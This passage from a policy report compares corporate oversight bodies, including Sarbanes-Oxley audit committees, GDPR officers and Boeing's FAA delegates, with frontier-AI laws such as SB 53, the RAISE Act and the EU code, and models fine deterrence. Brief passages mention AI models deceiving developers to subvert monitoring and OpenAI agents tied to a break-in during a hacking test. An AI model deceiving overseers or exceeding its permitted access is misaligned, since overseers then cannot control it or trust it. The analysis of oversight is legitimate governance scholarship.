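A research study also follows a written plan, while an AI model may turn out to have abilities that nobody planned. IRBs are therefore a better precedent for approving a project at the start than for deciding whether a finished model is safe to release.

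### Audit committees after Enron

Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it had an audit committee chaired by an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. The committee appeared highly qualified but failed to stop one of the largest accounting frauds in American history.

Congress answered Enron's collapse, and an even larger fraud at the telecoms company WorldCom, with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act made stock exchanges refuse to list a company unless its audit committee met several conditions:

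- Members must be independent directors who take no consulting or advisory fees from the company.
- The committee, not management, hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor.
- The committee must have a procedure for complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees.
- It can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must pay for them.

The Act added other controls alongside the committee. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the accounts, and either can be imprisoned for up to 20 years for wilfully certifying false ones. A new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the audit firms. The Act also protects employees of listed companies from retaliation if they report fraud.

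GAO's *Financial Restatements* (2006) found that after the Act, the share of listed companies announcing corrections to their accounts because of errors or fraud rose, from 3.7 percent in 2002 to 6.8 percent in 2005. This could reflect better detection rather than worse accounts, because a correction requires both an error and somebody who catches it. Suppose 100 companies have serious errors and auditors catch 30 of them. If a new law cuts the number with errors to 80 and helps auditors catch 60, corrections will double even though fewer companies have errors.

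Later figures fit that explanation. Susan Scholz's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States* found that restatements peaked in 2006 and had fallen by more than half by 2012. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that companies increasingly used accounting judgements to flatter their profits until 2002, and then did so much less. Some switched to methods such as cutting research spending to meet a profit target. Auditors find it harder to object to these methods because the accounts describe them correctly.

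It is much less clear that audit committees caused the improvement, because so much else changed at the same time. Studies of companies before the Act had mixed results. *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements* (Abbott, Parker and Peters, 2004) found that companies with fully independent committees were less likely to have to correct their accounts. *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2005) found no such effect from independence, but it did find that corrections were less likely when the board or audit committee had an independent director with financial expertise. Both studies compare companies that chose their own directors, and careful companies may simply be more likely to choose independent or expert ones. It is even harder to establish whether fraud itself fell, because researchers can count only discovered frauds.

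Even so, this is probably the best record of the four. Its most useful lesson for AI is that an auditor hired by an independent committee is less likely to lose the client for reporting honestly, which was the danger in the earlier example of a dishonest audit. Under the White House accord, a board committee will receive the outside auditor's reports, which is weaker than having the sole right to hire and dismiss the auditor.

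Accountants also have detailed rules for what counts as a sale or a debt, and a company that invents profits will eventually run short of cash. AI safety has no equivalent rules, so a review committee at an AI company could have every power the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives audit committees and still not know what its auditor should check.

### Data protection officers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires a data protection officer in public bodies and in organisations whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer advises the organisation, checks whether it complies and deals with the regulator. The organisation must involve the officer in good time and provide enough resources. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it.

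However, a data protection officer can't stop management from going ahead against their advice. The officer is protected only from dismissal for performing their duties, so an employer can try to find another reason. Some countries go further. In Germany, an employer generally needs a serious cause to dismiss an officer if the law requires it to have one.

In 2023, 25 regulators investigated how the rules on data protection officers were working. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the regulators together, summarised 17,490 replies to their questionnaires in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). Most of the report's figures are means or medians of national results.

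| Subject | What the law requires | What respondents reported |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Enough to do the job | Sufficient in 91 percent of cases where regulators surveyed only private bodies, and 66 percent where they surveyed only public ones |
| Time | No fixed amount | About 46 percent of officers worked full time |
| Instructions | None about how to do the job | About 14 percent of officers received them |
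| Conflicts of interest | Other duties must not conflict | About 17 percent took part in decisions on how to use personal data |
| Access to the top | Direct reporting to the highest level of management | About 17 percent had no expectation of reporting there |
| Retaliation | No dismissal or penalty for doing the job | At most 4.35 percent in any country |

The EDPB called these results encouraging because most data protection officers said they had the means to do their work and that organisations followed their opinions "quite well". This suggests that an adviser without a veto can have some influence when a regulator might check on the organisation.

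There are reasons to discount this evidence, though. More than 15,000 of the replies came from organisations describing their own compliance, and only 2,382 from the officers themselves. Answers about compliance were also more positive in formal investigations than in large anonymous surveys, perhaps because respondents were careful about what they admitted to a regulator who knew who they were. And the low figure for retaliation doesn't measure how many officers kept quiet to avoid it. One regulator noted that officers may hesitate to criticise an employer who could cut their budget.

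The campaign group noyb got more negative answers when it surveyed more than 1,000 data protection professionals for *GDPR: a culture of non-compliance?* (2024). About 74 percent thought a regulator who walked into an average company would find relevant violations. noyb brings complaints against companies, and its survey may have attracted disillusioned respondents. Still, most large organisations can have data protection officers who are mostly content with their own position, while many of those organisations break the law.

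Conflicts of interest arise partly because an employer can save money by adding the role of data protection officer to the job of somebody it already employs, such as the head of a department, who then has to check their own decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that an officer can't hold a post that involves deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data. Regulators have sometimes enforced this principle. In 2022 Berlin's data protection authority fined a company €525,000 because its officer also managed two firms that processed data for it.

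A law requiring every AI company to appoint a safety officer could produce similar results, with some useful advice but also quite a few officers who have too little time or too many other duties.

### Boeing's in-house certifiers

Aviation is the closest case to AI, because the regulator relies on a company's own experts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, and the law lets it delegate some of the work. Boeing has held a broad delegation since 2009. More than 1,000 of its staff, known as unit members, approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them, but in this work they exercise a government power and can refuse to sign off.

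Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing had a warning about two years before the first crash. A House committee investigating the crashes found a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the employees with authority delegated by the FAA perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021), the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that these employees were adequately independent.

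In 2021, Boeing moved management of the unit members away from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson whom unit members could approach. Congress had meanwhile ordered an expert review. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, held over 250 interviews and published its findings in February 2024 as FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

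It found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but not removed them, particularly in decisions on pay and on whom to furlough first. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they hadn't asked for. Company supervisors who influenced an engineer's pay and career also took part in the yearly audit of that engineer's certification work. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.

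The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms were working, but Boeing had none. Employees also doubted that Speak Up, the company's reporting system, was anonymous, and preferred to report concerns to their managers. But a manager might have to investigate a complaint from within their own chain of command.

The FAA caused some of the trouble. Its staff told the panel that, in some cases, Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled the unit members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. An inside reviewer who refuses to sign takes a personal risk, and has less reason to take it if the regulator's managers may give in to the company.

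In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). A year later it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, less than the company's revenue for one hour, for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including hundreds of quality-control faults. In one violation, an employee pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the unit member had found that the aircraft didn't meet the standards. Such pressure evidently continued after the reorganisation.

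Delegation has existed for decades, and commercial flying is very safe, so the system must do some good. Unit members presumably catch many problems that the public never hears about. But aviation also has detailed standards, a regulator with staff inside the industry and thorough investigations of every major crash, all of which AI lacks. If employees felt pressure to sign even with those safeguards, a reviewer at an AI company would probably feel more.

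### Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a theory that explains how a law can produce review bodies everywhere and change rather little. Edelman worked on American laws against discrimination at work, and set out the full argument in *Working Law* (2016). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Congress passes a vague law. It forbids discrimination but doesn't specify what an employer must do to comply.
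2. Employers want to show that they are complying, so their lawyers and personnel managers create visible structures such as policies, equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures.
3. The structures spread, because other employers copy them and professionals recommend them as good practice.
4. Managers run the structures with business aims in mind. A complaint about discrimination becomes a personality clash to smooth over.
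5. Judges, who also need some way to tell what compliance looks like, begin to treat the structures as evidence of it, often without asking whether they work.

By the last step, employers have in effect helped to write the law that governs them. Edelman called this legal endogeneity.

In 1998, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could defend itself in some sexual harassment cases by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the remedies it offered. After that, a written policy and a complaints procedure could help an employer in court even if its employees were too frightened to complain.

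*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to employers' structures more often over time, and were most likely to do so when the plaintiffs had little clout.

Symbolic structures can still do some good. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 private workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, but making particular people responsible for progress, through a committee or dedicated staff, did more. Edelman's theory is therefore a reason to test such structures rather than to do without them.

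### Which cases fit the theory

Boeing fits this pattern well, except that a regulator, the FAA, rather than a judge accepted the company's safety management system, in 2020. Four years later, the expert panel found that the procedures followed the official framework but many employees didn't know what the system was for. Boeing tracked how many people had completed the training but not whether they had learned anything from it.

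In 2021 a Delaware court let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over the two 737 MAX crashes, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety until after the second crash. Insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case. Other companies with dangerous products could conclude that they need a safety committee, but the ruling gives them less reason to make it effective. An AI company's directors might reason the same way.

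Institutional review boards (IRBs), which review research on human participants, are partly symbolic. Inspectors mostly check their minutes and procedures, and nobody knows how well the boards protect participants. But the boards do reject studies and require changes, and researchers complain about the delays, which they wouldn't do if review were only symbolic.

Many organisations have appointed a data protection officer with too little time or independence, which fits the early steps of the theory. The last step fits less well, because the Court of Justice and some regulators have refused to accept the title alone as compliance.

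Audit committees fit the pattern of symbolic review least well, at least since 2002. Enron's committee was almost purely symbolic. Now an audit firm tests the accounts, a regulator inspects the audit firm, and executives can go to prison for lying, so a committee that exists only on paper is easier to expose.

### Why some mandates work better

The table compares the four systems on the features that seem to matter most.

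| System | Standard | Inspection | Personal liability | Protection for reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit committees | Detailed accounting rules | A regulator inspects the auditors | Executives certify the accounts and can go to prison | No other pay from the company; legal protection for whistleblowers |
| IRBs | Broad criteria | Rare | Little | Rules on conflicts of interest, but no special security |
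| Data protection officers | A detailed law with many matters of judgement | Varies by country | Fines fall mainly on the organisation | No dismissal or penalty for doing the job |
| Boeing's unit members | Detailed engineering rules | Close, but the FAA sometimes gave way | Little in practice | Rules against interference, but managers influence pay |

Only the audit committee has all four features. There are too few cases to calculate how much each feature contributes, but the failures suggest that none is enough alone. Boeing's certifiers had clear standards and a regulator close at hand, but the company controlled their careers. Data protection officers are protected from dismissal but cannot stop a project. IRBs can stop a project, but they apply loose criteria and inspectors seldom visit.

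The table has no column for the power to stop work because that power doesn't distinguish the better systems from the worse ones. IRBs and Boeing's unit members both have it, while an audit committee's main power is its control over the auditor.

Personal liability is probably the most neglected of the four in proposals for AI. After the 737 MAX crashes, prosecutors charged one Boeing pilot with deceiving the FAA, and a jury acquitted him. No senior executive faced charges. By contrast, an executive who signs a false statement about a company's accounts commits a clearly defined crime.

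The biggest obstacle to copying the audit committee is that lawmakers can't yet define a safe model as precisely as accountants define revenue. But they could write clear rules about the process, and require the chief executive to certify personally that the review body had received every test result and incident report before a release. A prosecutor could prove that certification false without proving that the model was dangerous.

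## What Western and South Korean law now requires, and whether the penalties matter

AI laws in California, New York, the European Union and South Korea mostly require developers to manage serious risks, document how they do it and report to the authorities. None of them requires a chief executive to certify that reviewers saw every test result, or a company to get a review body's consent before it releases a general-purpose model. China's measures go further in one respect by requiring some companies to have an ethics committee.

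The table gives the basic terms as of December 2026. New York's law takes effect in January.

| Law | Who has the main safety duties | Start date | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
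| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developers above the same two thresholds | 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| The EU's AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
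| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses whose AI systems took at least 10^26 operations to train, among other conditions | 22 January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

### California lets companies write their own rules

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it weighs risk assessments when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and what internal governance makes sure that staff follow the process.

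A company could write that its chief executive makes every release decision after hearing from the safety team, and that it hires outside testers when it sees a need. That would probably satisfy the law, although the company would have no review committee and no regular outside evaluation. Its public report on each new frontier model would have to state how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months, but the public can't see these summaries.

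SB 53 probably helps reviewers most by protecting whistleblowers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the Act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also have an anonymous reporting channel and share its reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with those a report accuses. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

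A channel like this could carry bad news to directors such as OpenAI's. But the new protection covers only reports to recipients listed in the statute, which don't include outside researchers or journalists. It would not cover messages like those between OpenAI's three dismissed researchers and Ryan Greenblatt.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and the break-in at Hugging Face may have fallen outside it. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and nothing public suggests damage near the $1 billion that would make it a catastrophe under the Act. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic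 risk. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, so lawyers could argue over whether it was designed to elicit what they did.

Lawmakers weakened the bill as it moved through the legislature. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

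### New York adds a regulator

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the Act into line with California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish a framework and follow it, as in California, but will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither state requires an outside audit.

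According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, the amendments cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. They also gave a new office in the Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and pay its running costs, according to BillTrack50.

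The office may matter more than the fines. California's attorney general normally has to learn of a violation and then sue, while the office has its own income and can question a company before anything goes wrong. It could also write rules requiring companies to describe their governance more specifically. How much it does will depend on whether it can hire people who understand the models.

### Europe's named responsibilities and outside testers

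The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Signing it is optional, but a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

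The safety chapter requires a company to allocate four kinds of responsibility:

- Oversight. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, supervises how the company manages systemic risks.
- Ownership. Named managers are responsible for dealing with the risks.
- Support and monitoring. A senior person such as a chief risk officer keeps track of the process, and may not also run the research that creates the risks.
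- Assurance. An internal audit team or its equivalent checks whether the process works and reports to the directors or another independent body.

The company must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This arrangement is the closest thing in Western AI law to a required internal review body. The fourth responsibility resembles the audit team that Jonas Schuett proposed. But the code doesn't give any of these people the right to stop a release against management's wishes.

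Companies also have considerable freedom to choose who oversees them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal obligations in California and Europe, gives oversight for EU purposes to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited. The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, sees material changes to the framework. A parent company usually chooses its subsidiary's directors, so they may be less likely to stand up to it.

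The code is stricter than either state's law on outside evaluation. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release, with two main exceptions. It may skip them if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone suitable. The second exception is reasonable while qualified testers are scarce, but it gives a company a reason not to search hard. The evaluators can't block a release, because the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

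The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model directly or through experts it appoints, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This gives officials, rather than a company's own review body, the power to stop a model, and they would normally use it after the model is on the market.

### South Korea's optional committees

South Korea's AI Basic Act lets companies, universities and research institutes set up a "private autonomous" AI ethics committee. The committee checks whether the organisation follows the government's ethics principles, looks into safety and human rights in its research and development, and trains staff. It must include both men and women, someone able to judge social and ethical questions, and someone who doesn't work for the organisation.

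The Act sets standards for a committee but doesn't require anyone to have one, so a company that dislikes the conditions can choose not to form a committee. Requiring an outside member is still a useful minimum, and the provision may encourage organisations that already wanted a committee.

The developer of a very large system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have arrangements for monitoring and handling accidents, and send the results to the ministry. If it doesn't, the ministry can order it to stop or correct the violation, and can fine it for disobeying the order. For a large developer, the order would matter much more than a $20,000 fine, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

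### Federal attempts to override the states

An executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). Skadden warned in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act.

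However, an executive order can't repeal a state law. The administration would have to persuade a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it, and Congress had passed no such statute by early December 2026. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it. California and New York can also let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, though Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* shows that New York would still get copies of the reports.

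The FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's blueprint, both discussed earlier, would limit what states may require. The blueprint would suit companies partly because it builds on mild state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the most ambitious state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice had passed.

### A disputed promise

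About a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cyber risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

For models at that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misalignment, such as close monitoring, before large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and called its wording ambiguous. That condition appears in the framework's description of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards. The Midas Project's reading seems more natural, though OpenAI's is not absurd.

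OpenAI also cited its Safety Advisory Group, which had judged that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company was therefore using its own review committee's opinion as evidence that it had obeyed the law, much as the employers in Lauren Edelman's research relied on their grievance procedures. The committee may have been right, but OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

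The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

### OpenAI's second framework

Between those two disputes, in May, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under SB 53. OpenAI can be fined for breaking it. The older Preparedness Framework stays in force as company policy. Not For Private Gain calls the new document "watered-down" and says it casts doubt on OpenAI's commitment to whatever it leaves out.

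| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models at the highest danger level | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No promise to halt development |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with third-parties" if it thinks a release warrants it and testing is available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
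| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses danger levels and safeguards, then recommends what to do | Its recommendations inform the written case for accepting a risk |
| Internal use | Covers major new agents that only staff use | Covers internal use "in some cases" |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
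| Types of risk | Biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; manipulation; loss of control |

The promise to halt development is the most serious loss. A general duty to apply "appropriate" measures has also replaced the specific safeguard at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

Critics make too much of some other differences. The promise of outside testing was already conditional, and the Preparedness Framework expressly lets OpenAI's leaders make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group. Well before the new document appeared, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework didn't bind the company to much.

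The new framework is stronger in some ways. It covers smaller disasters and more types of risk. It also omits a clause that, under certain conditions, lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI also promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, although it decides what is acceptable.

OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the new document covers specific regulatory obligations. The Preparedness Framework also defines catastrophe differently from the statutes and doesn't depend on their computing thresholds. These are sensible reasons for a separate legal document, but they don't explain why that document couldn't include the promise to halt.

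SB 53's incentives may explain this. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework but not for adopting a weak one, so every extra promise adds legal risk. A careful lawyer would advise the company to promise as little as the law allows. The company can also withdraw a promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

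Two documents from one company can't establish that companies generally promise less when their promises are enforceable. The comparison is also imperfect because the Frontier Governance Framework is only the public summary of the fuller document that the EU's code requires, which may contain stronger commitments. And the law does apply indirectly to the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so California could fine OpenAI for falsely claiming to follow this voluntary policy, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

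OpenAI has since also acted on the voluntary document, slowing work on Astra in August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the same month the company began revising the Preparedness Framework and introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent. For a company of OpenAI's size, that monitoring must cost far more than $1 million, so fear of California's fine can't have been the main reason.

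### When a fine is large enough

A fine deters a company from skipping a review only if

*q·F > G*,

where *F* is the fine, *q* is the chance that an authority imposes it, and *G* is what the company gains by skipping the review.

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $185 million a day. California's maximum fine equals about eight minutes of that revenue. New York's fine for a repeat violation equals about 23 minutes, and South Korea's about ten seconds.

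Now take an imaginary company with the same revenue that is deciding whether to skip a review. The example makes these assumptions:

- The review would delay a new model by 14 days.
- Five percent of the company's revenue depends on the launch, and it would lose that revenue for good during the delay.
- Skipping the review is a violation, and there is an even chance that the company pays the maximum fine for it.
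- The company looks only at revenue and fines, and ignores costs, lawsuits and its reputation.

The gain from skipping the review is then 0.05 × 14 × $185 million, or about $129 million.

| Fine | Maximum (*F*) | Expected fine (*q* = 0.5) | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, as in California | $1 million | $0.5 million | 0.4 percent |
| 3 percent of turnover, if annual turnover is four times the latest quarter ($68 billion) | $2.04 billion | $1.02 billion | About 790 percent |
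| 3 percent of turnover, if annual turnover is four times the same quarter a year earlier ($5.6 billion) | $168 million | $84 million | 65 percent |

The $1 million fine wouldn't deter the company even if it were certain to pay. If the chance of a fine were 50 percent, California would need to prove about 260 separate violations to change the company's decision. The European fine, based on current turnover, would deter the company if the chance of paying it were above roughly 6 percent.

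The last row matters for a fast-growing company because the EU's cap depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion. If the Commission uses the year before its decision, as it does in competition cases, a slow investigation would raise the cap. The Commission can also fine less than the maximum. If the fine were a tenth of the $2.04 billion and the company had an even chance of having to pay it, the expected fine would be $102 million, and the company would again do better by skipping the review.

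The result also depends on the size of the gain. If customers would buy the model two weeks later, the company would lose little by waiting, and a small fine might be enough to make it wait. If they would switch to a rival permanently, the gain could be far above $129 million. Under SB 53, the chance of a fine is zero if the company never promised the review in its framework.

Small fines can still enforce duties that cost little to meet. If a transparency report costs $200,000 in staff time and a company that doesn't publish it has an even chance of a $1 million fine, publishing is cheaper. California's penalties suit a law that mainly requires disclosure, but they are too small to enforce a promise to hold back a valuable product.

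### Stop power, liability and personal penalties

The power to block a release takes away the gain from skipping the review. If a committee or an official must approve a model before release, and somebody enforces that rule, skipping the review doesn't get the model to customers any sooner. The power to withdraw a model after release can also make skipping the review unprofitable. In the example, a 30-day withdrawal would cost the company about $277 million in lost revenue. If the chance of withdrawal is 50%, the expected loss is about $139 million, slightly more than the gain from skipping the review, even without a fine.

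The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model may therefore matter as much as its power to fine, but it is harder to use. Businesses and hospitals may already depend on the model, so officials may hesitate to withdraw it over a missed review if it hasn't hurt anyone.

Liability grows with the danger, so it could deter a company from skipping the review when a small fixed fine can't. But a company that sees only a small chance of having to pay will still skip it, as in the earlier example of a $50 billion accident.

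Personal penalties work differently because a corporate fine, even a very large one, falls mainly on shareholders and not on the people who make the decision. Suppose an executive will get a $1 million bonus if the model launches on time. If launching also carried an even chance of a $3 million personal fine, the expected cost would be $1.5 million and the executive would be better off waiting. The law would have to stop the company from paying the fine on the executive's behalf, a rule it wouldn't need for a prison sentence.

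None of the four laws penalises an executive personally for skipping a review. A law that did would have to specify which executive is responsible, since a company could otherwise assign the signing to someone with little say over the launch.
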